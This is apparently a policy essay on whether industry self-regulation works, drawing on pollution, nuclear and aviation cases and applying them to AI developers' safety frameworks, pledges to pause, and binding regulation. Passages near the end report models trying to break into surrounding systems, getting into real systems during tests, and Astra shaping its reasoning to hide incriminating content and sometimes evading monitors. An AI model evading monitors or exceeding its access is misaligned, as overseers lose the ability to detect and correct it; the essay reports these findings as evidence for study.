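The best evidence on independent checking comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). The state required industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose a customer.

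Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, they made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, without warning, to check the auditors' work.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

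Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the rules, rather than the auditors' character, explain the improvement.

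The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. The trial doesn't show how much each change contributed, because most plants in the new system got them all at once. It would be useful to know whether central payment alone is enough, since it is much cheaper than repeating measurements.

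More frequent inspections do not always reduce pollution. In a related experiment, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the same four economists helped Gujarat's regulator inspect some plants more than twice as often. Inspectors recorded more violations, but the regulator did not impose costly penalties more often, and average pollution didn't fall significantly.

American evidence suggests that inspection also affects whether companies keep promises to police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to look for their own violations and report them in return for lower penalties. These plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and less likely to if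 they had a history of breaking the rules.

Short and Toffel also found that plants followed through better when they made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that is singled out and threatened may make a promise it doesn't mean, just to end the threat. Regular inspection seems to help when the promise is sincere. The study wasn't an experiment, so companies that volunteered without a threat may have cared more about compliance from the start.

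| Scheme | Who checked | Possible penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | The companies | Expulsion, which the association had not used | No faster fall in pollution, but fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Certifiers hired by the companies | Discipline by the association | No detectable further change |
| Food Standards Agency's salt targets | Companies, government surveys and a food database | None in law | Average intake fell 15% in eight years |
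| Responsibility Deal | Mainly companies, with government surveys | None | Yearly fall in intake slowed by more than 40% |
| INPO | Its staff and people from other plants | Dearer insurance, and a regulator that can close plants | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, but no comparison group |
| 737 MAX certification | Largely Boeing employees | Regulator could refuse approval | Two crashes |
| Gujarat, usual audits | Auditors chosen and paid by the plant | Action by the state regulator | Most violations hidden |
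| Gujarat, reformed audits | Auditors assigned at random and paid centrally | Action by the state regulator | 80% fewer false passes, and less pollution |

### When does self-regulation work?

These cases suggest five conditions for success. None of them is a law of nature, and at least one case puts each under strain.

The evidence from Gujarat directly supports using **checkers who don't depend on the company**, and the 737 MAX shows what can happen when checkers depend on the company for their salaries. INPO fits less well, because the industry runs it and borrows its inspectors from other operators. But those inspectors don't work for the plant they are grading, and their own employers would suffer if they overlooked a danger there. Independence from the company under inspection may therefore matter more than independence from the industry. Inspectors from the industry also understand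 the machinery, and an independent outsider can be useless without that knowledge.

**Measurable results help only if companies have some reason to care about them.** The Food Standards Agency could compare the salt in a loaf of bread with a target, while Responsible Care let each company decide what counted as progress. But the Responsibility Deal also had numerical salt targets, and salt intake still fell more slowly than it had under the agency. Davis-Besse shows that a plant can have good figures on everyday performance while nobody is measuring a rare and serious danger.

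Breaking a rule pays, on average, when the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught is less than the money saved. If a developer would save $50 million by skipping a month of tests, and checkers catch one breach in five, the penalty must be above $250 million to make skipping them unprofitable. If checkers catch four in five, a penalty above $62.5 million is enough. This helps explain why better checking had little effect when it didn't lead to larger penalties, as with Gujarat's extra inspections.

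The early salt programme is the hardest case to reconcile with this condition, since it made progress without fines. Its targets were cheap to meet if all companies moved together, so c was small. The agency also published companies' commitments, and the government could still legislate later. Firms may keep promises that cost them little even when penalties are weak, but that gives little reason to expect them to keep a promise that would delay a product worth billions.

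Nuclear operators feared that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Chemical companies had the same fear after Bhopal, but it did not make them cut pollution faster. Fear of shared losses seems to make companies act mainly on dangers that the public will notice and blame on the industry. This fear is also stronger in industries with few companies, because each bears more of the damage it causes.

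**Self-regulation tended to work better when caution didn't drive customers to a rival.** Food manufacturers cut salt together, and most nuclear utilities had no rivals. Boeing, however, was competing with Airbus. Reactors that utilities sold to owners who faced competition are an exception because they became safer, but those owners lost money whenever a safety problem kept a reactor idle.

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who could be a regulator, an independent certifier or even the press. Later evidence mostly supports this, with two qualifications. The record of Responsible Care's certifiers suggests that outsiders need financial independence from the company as well as access to its plants, and the early salt programme suggests that strong penalties are not always necessary when companies lose little by restraining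 themselves.

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often self-regulation fails. Investigators examined the 737 MAX because it crashed, but the FAA had delegated certification work to manufacturers for decades, during which flying became extremely safe. If nine in ten aircraft designs went through delegated certification, about nine in ten certification failures would involve delegation even if delegation had no effect on safety. Barkett and colleagues chose their disasters for the quality of the records, so their cases are also a poor guide to how often self-regulation fails.

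INPO has the opposite bias, because people study it for its famous success. Many other schemes have probably done a little good or none and received less attention. The Responsible Care studies and the Gujarat trial deserve more weight because their samples include good performers as well as bad ones. But researchers studied Responsible Care partly because American factories must report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries, so the schemes that researchers can measure may not be typical.

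### Which conditions do AI developers meet?

Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few in number. Only about a dozen have published safety frameworks, so each accounts for a large share of the industry's reputation. In the clean-up example above, one of ten equal companies would get back $10 million of the $100 million benefit, enough to cover its costs. Self-regulation is therefore less hopeless than it would be among 180 companies.

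AI developers partly share the fear of a common loss, because a catastrophe caused by one developer's model could turn the public against all of them and lead to strict new laws. But rivals could gain customers from a smaller failure. The chemical industry's experience suggests that developers will cooperate most readily on preventing accidents that would make headlines, and least on harms that build up slowly or are hard to trace to a model.

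Independent checking of AI developers is at an early stage. Some developers let outside organisations test their models, and OpenAI asked METR to examine the Hugging Face attack. But a developer usually decides whom to invite and what they may see, so testers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. This gives developers the same kind of power over their checkers that Gujarat's plants had over their auditors, many of whom reported false results. It doesn't mean that AI testers do the same, and METR's reputation depends on its candour.

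Under a copy of the Gujarat system, AI developers would pay into a common fund, and an outside body would assign qualified testers to each new model and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The main difficulty would be finding enough qualified testers because, as Barkett and colleagues point out, expertise in the most advanced models accumulates inside the companies that build them. INPO solved a similar problem by borrowing engineers from other plants, but OpenAI is unlikely to want a team from Anthropic to have access to its unreleased models. One compromise could be to use retired or seconded staff who agree not to work for a competitor for some time.

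AI developers also measure safety poorly. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, which is more specific than Responsible Care's promise of ongoing reduction. But developers largely choose the tests and decide what the results mean, and they have no common measure of how often their models cause harm or come close to it. A shared record of incidents, including those a developer caught in time, would be the nearest equivalent to counting emergency shutdowns. Without one, outsiders can check whether a developer followed its procedures but not whether those procedures made its models safer.

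AI developers have no penalty like the one in INPO's system, where a poor grade from other operators can raise a company's insurance bill. Creating one would be hard. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far companies can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement, and developers that agreed to delay releases might run into the same problem. California's law lets a public authority penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. That provides some of the outside pressure that Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s, though a developer can still avoid penalties by setting itself modest rules.

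Developers are furthest from meeting the condition on competition. Nuclear utilities could spend an extra month on repairs without losing customers to another reactor, while a developer that delays a model may lose both customers and researchers. The early salt programme offers a partial solution, because it let companies take the same step at the same time. But a food company can check a competitor's salt levels by buying the product and testing it. A developer can't see how long a rival tested an unreleased model, so it would need a trustworthy outsider to confirm that the rival was keeping to the agreement.

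## Have AI developers kept their own safety commitments?

AI developers have kept many of their safety promises, especially those that required little sacrifice. Their record is worse on promises that could stop a release, and four of the leading developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause when a model becomes too dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have made some sacrifices by delaying or restricting powerful models, but only for weeks or months.

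### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find dangers, protecting the models from theft and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

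*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on evidence each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed a year after the first group.

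Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies got nothing. (One table in the paper gives Palantir full marks here, which would raise the average to 23%.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, so a company with an excellent but secret programme would score the same as one with no programme. The companies had not agreed to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it detects theft by its own staff.

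The scores can also be too high. Half the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures, but still got the full four points, out of 30, for labelling such content. The share of promises that companies kept could therefore be higher or lower than the 53% average.

Vague wording made the scoring harder. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% before the team discussed the rest. Two people guessing yes or no with equal odds would agree on about 50%. If careful readers can't agree on whether a company has met a commitment, critics will struggle to prove that it broke one.

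One indicator covered safety teams, because the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams". To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot developer, passed. Both had made trust and safety checks part of their launch preparations.

OpenAI failed on this indicator. Wang and colleagues ignored news reports and leaks, so the closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team that year did not affect the score. They also had no reason to score OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to that team, because the pledge was not one of the White House commitments. The commitment to empower safety teams set no minimum for staff or money, so a company could dissolve a team without clearly breaking the commitment.

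The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside investors more than the other four members do, had the two highest scores. This is only slight evidence against the idea that investors' money makes developers break their promises, because the scores measure what companies published, and some companies would have published it anyway. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models.

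### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. This promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. METR later counted twelve published policies, so at most 60% of the twenty companies that eventually signed had published one.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported in its AI Safety Index that Z.ai had still not published a framework, and it advised Mistral, a French developer, to publish a full one. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu. The institute gave the same advice to Alibaba and DeepSeek, which were not among the original sixteen signatories.

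The companies in Seoul also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. This promise does little to constrain a company whose framework doesn't connect those thresholds to decisions. The institute found that xAI had published a framework but had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

The Index covers much more than the Seoul promises. Researchers collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

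| Developer | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Governance, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

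These grades compare companies with the panel's idea of good practice rather than with their own promises, so a company that promised nothing and did nothing would fail without breaking a commitment. The finding most directly about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did.

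One objection to the grades is that the graders may be biased. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had already concluded a year earlier, in its *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, that "self-regulation simply isn't working". The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the campaigners on the panel graded more harshly than the others.

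Mistral instead complained to Axios that the Index penalises developers who let customers download and adapt their models and add their own safety controls. That may be a fair criticism of Mistral's overall grade, but it does not explain why the company had not published a full framework two years after promising one.

A panel with strong views probably grades companies lower than other experts would, so the letter grades are less reliable than the ranking. The finding about pauses is more reliable because it depends much less on the panel's opinions. The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI are the best documented, and anyone can compare the old and new wording of their commitments.

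### Why did Anthropic stop promising to pause?

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, "implicitly" required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage. Anthropic later called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

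Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them. In a version from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but it did not promise to do so.

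The old pledge had always contained an exception. GovAI explains that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to cross one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to make a case to the US government for regulation. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards for future models and adds stronger ones if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

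Anthropic kept the protections it already had, including its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. It also agreed to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. The main losses concern future models. The old policy would have required security strong enough to keep out government hackers at a higher danger level, but the new one only recommends it for the whole industry.

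Anthropic gave three main reasons for the revision:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
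- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

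Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy and had always warned that it might if competitors did not follow similar rules. But he accepted that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise. In a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who promised what.

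Anthropic did not hide the exceptions, which were in the published text. But a company that benefits from looking cautious has a duty to correct people who think it has promised more than it has, and GovAI says Anthropic failed to do this. Some people joined or defended the company partly because they thought it had promised more.

Two GovAI researchers were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive after studying it. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it will not follow. They also worried less than others about losing the pledge to pause because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to do so. This is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it also suggests that the industry's best-known safety promise was never likely to be kept.

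### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to respond to rivals in a similar way. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

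- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason was that a rival's unsafe model would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. This is sometimes true. If anyone can download a model that helps people write computer viruses, a second company prevents little harm by refusing the same help. The argument is weaker for models that could act against their developers' wishes, because each one adds a separate danger.

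The third condition limits the damage less than it seems to. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 out of 100 and a rival launches a model whose safeguards score 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. If the rival had a similar rule and another company launched a model at 20, both could drop to just above 20. The first condition should prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

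The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI revised the framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. More frequent releases are a commercial choice, so this part of the revision adapted the testing to the launch schedule. Automated tests may still be better than slow ones if they find the same dangers.

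OpenAI's framework also stopped covering persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle the problem through its usage policies. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks in version 3.0 of its own framework and, according to GovAI, did not explain why.

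### Unworkable rules and expensive ones

Some of the main changes Anthropic and OpenAI have made to their safety commitments corrected unworkable rules, which the company could not have followed with any reasonable amount of time and money. Others relaxed rules that the company could have followed by accepting a delay or a large bill.

| Change | Company's reason | Could it have followed the old rule? |
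|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (2026) | Pausing alone would help less careful rivals | Yes, at a very high cost |
| Anthropic turns its strictest security rules into advice for the industry (2026) | One company can't meet them alone | Not at the highest level; uncertain below it |
| Anthropic stops promising a full safety argument for models that can do a junior researcher's job (2026) | Detailed rules for future models were too rigid | Probably |
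| OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival has weaker ones (2025) | The rival's model raises the risk anyway | Yes, though it might lose customers |

Anthropic's complaint about unclear thresholds is valid, but the company had already found a way around the problem. When it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it assumed the model had and added the safeguards. In May 2025, it did this by introducing stronger filters and security for models that might help people make biological weapons, and it later described the cost as reasonable. The old rule therefore worked despite the uncertainty, at least while the safeguards were affordable.

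Keeping the pledge to pause would have been costly but possible, since a developer can always stop training. Anthropic argues that pausing while others continued would make the world less safe. That is true only if the developers who overtook it were less careful and its pause did little to slow them down. The second assumption is uncertain. In some of the race models described earlier, rivals partly match a slowdown if they believe it is real, and dropping the pledge makes any future slowdown harder to believe. The first assumption may be correct for Anthropic, but any developer can say the same about its own rivals, and if they all do, none will pause.

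No public evidence shows that investors asked for the change. Anthropic announced a funding round the same month, but the timing is only weak evidence of investor pressure. Commercial pressure probably mattered more generally. Anthropic fears that if it falls behind, it will lose both influence over safety and customers, and the two concerns are hard to separate because it funds its safety research by selling its models.

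Anthropic's revision was partly learning and partly drift by Barkett and colleagues' criterion, since unclear test results and rivals' behaviour both contributed. OpenAI's exception was a response to rivals. The evidence that Google DeepMind and Meta retreated rests mainly on the Index panel's judgement, so it is harder to tell whether they had good reasons.

Anthropic could have kept more of its promises despite competition from rivals. GovAI suggests that it could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require its board to approve every model above a certain capability level. Neither would give competitors much of an advantage. A staffing minimum would also be the first commitment of this kind to set a required size for a safety team.

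### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

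The danger was at least partly genuine, though some people suspected that the warnings were partly marketing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its strongest model, but the restricted release also brought it publicity and closer ties with important organisations, so it may have lost little overall.

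### Did OpenAI pause over a cyber-risk rating?

OpenAI's posts show two pauses with different causes. News reports in August 2026 described a single pause after the company gave a high danger rating to Astra, a model it had not yet released.

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July, in which Astra was not involved. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, presents this pause alongside the concerns about Astra, so the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the pause more clearly to the period after the attack.

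The dates support the second account. OpenAI first concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for Astra on the night of 6 August, and announced this the next day. A two-week pause that had ended by 18 August must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached that conclusion.

The rating led to a narrower pause. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was stopping only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August while it sought more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

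Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development because of safety concerns. The company said that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not publish a total. It did say that its new monitoring needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors. The monitoring may be better evidence of commitment than the pauses, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it.

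OpenAI, however, did not follow its framework exactly. Under the 2025 version, the company should "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It stopped some of the work and let the rest continue under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that those controls were the new standard, so work that met them did not need to stop. That reading is defensible, but the company wrote the standard while the model was in development and also decided whether the model met it.

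OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it missed that target. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August, eleven days after its warning about Astra. Changing a safety rule just as it starts to apply invites suspicion, even if the new rule is stricter. The changes OpenAI described were mostly additions, such as wider monitoring and earlier alignment tests. OpenAI did not use its exception for careless rivals to justify releasing Astra.

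### Was Astra ready?

The test results suggest that the delay made Astra safer, although OpenAI ran most of the tests itself. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, with the usual safeguards turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Some of this improvement came from changes made long before August, so the delay does not explain all of it.

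OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a serious weakness. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it broke safety restrictions less often in ordinary tests. The company also limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Whether the release was a good decision depends on how much a company should rely on a model's good behaviour when the company is getting worse at catching bad behaviour.

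That August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its models had also got into real systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. Anthropic had once made the best-known promise to pause, yet it carried on, while OpenAI paused even though it had already given itself an exception for rivals. Anthropic may have had better safeguards, as it argued. But this one episode is enough to show that a framework's wording is an unreliable guide to what a developer will do.

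All these acts of restraint concerned hacking, which can hurt a developer's own customers and attract news coverage within days. As with accidents at chemical plants, restraint here is weak evidence of how companies would handle dangers that are slower or harder to trace.

Developers may also have commercial reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and a wave of resignations or another attack could have worried investors more than a delay of a few weeks would have. Freedman still expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check whether a model is safe.

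## Should safety rules be binding, and what should they require?

Good evidence supports binding rules that require developers to show outsiders how they test their models and that make it harder for developers to drop their own promises. Laws that specify how to test a model have less support, because the methods are still changing. The main current laws mostly avoid prescribing methods, but they contain little about safety staff, and none would clearly have prevented the team closures at OpenAI.

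### When outsiders bear the harm

One argument for binding rules has four premises:

- A serious AI accident could harm many people outside the company.
- The company would not pay for all of that harm.
- A company that escapes part of the cost spends too little on prevention.
- A law can correct this without doing more damage than it prevents.

There are now real examples of the first premise. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The AI models involved were not on sale, so the victims were not customers who could switch to a safer supplier.

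Opponents of new rules can argue that courts and customers already make careless companies pay. In the testing model described earlier, a firm that had to pay for the whole $20 billion accident would test for 6.0 months, the best period for everyone, without any safety rule. But a firm worth only $5 billion can't lose more than that, so it would test for 3.2 months. A firm that could pay in full, but whose victims had only an even chance of proving what caused the harm, would expect an accident to cost it $11 billion, including its own $2 billion loss, and would test for 4.8 months.

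Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that a company may expect the government to rescue it, and that the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. He finds that market pressure does more to prevent small accidents and product failures than to prevent catastrophes that hit strangers. The objection is therefore fairly strong for a chatbot that gives customers bad advice, but weak for a model that helps someone start an epidemic. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the law requires.

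### Can a developer slow down alone?

A second argument for binding rules is based on competition between developers. If a developer loses too many customers and researchers by being cautious, it must speed up again or fall behind, and only a rule that also binds its rivals removes this disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make AI's dangers more acute.

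*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, replied that the companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Recent events partly support him. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. But these delays lasted weeks, and no leading developer has stopped long enough to show what a year's pause would cost it.

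Amodei's better reason for wanting a law is that one careless company can endanger the public even if all the others are careful. That would be true even if slowing down cost nothing.

The harder objection is that American law does not bind developers in China. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American models on several tests, and Sacks warned that the United States could lose the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and a new rule adds two months to the time they take to develop each generation of models. If Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead disappears after four generations.

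Amodei would combine safety rules with measures to slow China down. Stanton lists these as export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, a block on remote access to data centres, better protection of model weights, and action against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Success would depend on how much Chinese developers rely on American chips and models. If they rely on them heavily, slower American progress would slow them too. The evidence therefore better supports a common rule for rivals within one country than the claim that such a rule would slow AI progress worldwide.

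### Promises that their makers can rewrite

Binding rules could also make promises more believable. A voluntary commitment restrains a company only while breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. The company can also change its own commitment once it becomes harder to keep, which is when other people most need to rely on it. Four leading AI developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause, which supports both points.

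The main danger of putting safety rules into law is that they may lock in immature methods. If legislators in 2023 had required the quick biology tests that Anthropic was using, developers might still have to run them, even though the results now provide little information about the risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

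Detailed rules can also let a developer pass every test the law requires without becoming any safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from disasters such as Bhopal and the loss of Challenger. The hazards it lists include easily gamed standards and "symbolic compliance", in which people carry out safety procedures as an end in themselves.

But a law can hold a developer to its promise without specifying the test. For example, it could forbid a developer from raising its danger thresholds without a regulator's consent, but let its staff replace any test as soon as they find a better one. The objection is a strong one against detailed technical rules, but much weaker against rules on who makes a decision, how much notice a company gives before changing its policy, and what it must publish.

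### Safety work that outsiders cannot see

The fourth argument is that customers, investors and the public can't see how much safety work a developer does, so they can't reward careful developers or punish careless ones. Developers usually disclose what makes them look good, and the Future of Life Institute's voluntary survey produced little data on safety staffing. This is probably the best-supported of the four arguments, and it justifies compulsory disclosure, which is also one of the cheapest rules.

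The usual objection to giving a regulator more power is regulatory capture, in which firms steer the regulator that should control them, or its rules. Capture can happen because the regulator depends on the firms for technical knowledge, as America's aviation regulator depended on Boeing, or because large firms support rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

People on both sides of the argument about AI regulation worry about AI companies' influence over it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that Vice-President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. People also move between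 policy research and the companies. One *Trust but Verify* author has since joined Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers has joined OpenAI.

The risk that firms will capture their regulator is a good reason to design it carefully, but a weak argument for self-regulation, because firms that regulate themselves already write and enforce the rules. A captured regulator would be worse than none if it gave the public false confidence or kept safer newcomers out of the market. Disclosure rules are harder to capture than an approval process, because journalists, researchers and rivals can use published figures without trusting the regulator's judgement.

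### Company plans with legal force

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out "enforced self-regulation", a middle course between a company's own policy and a detailed law. Each company writes safety rules that suit its own work, and a regulator approves them or sends them back for improvement. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. Company staff do most of the checking, and the regulator checks that they do it properly.

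Under the scheme, the head of the internal compliance group must tell the regulator if managers overrule them. If the same rule applied to the head of safety at an AI developer, that person would not need the power to block a release. The chief executive could still go ahead, but the regulator would know about the disagreement.

Ayres and Braithwaite also recommend a ladder of penalties. The regulator starts with persuasion and, if the company doesn't cooperate, moves to warnings, fines and finally the loss of its licence. A company that knows it could lose its licence has a reason to cooperate early. The nuclear operators' institute worked in a similar way because a public regulator backed it.

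A regulator needs enough expertise to recognise a weak plan, and AI expertise is concentrated in the companies. Approving a separate plan for every developer also takes time. If the regulator approves modest plans to avoid a dispute, the binding rules will be modest too.

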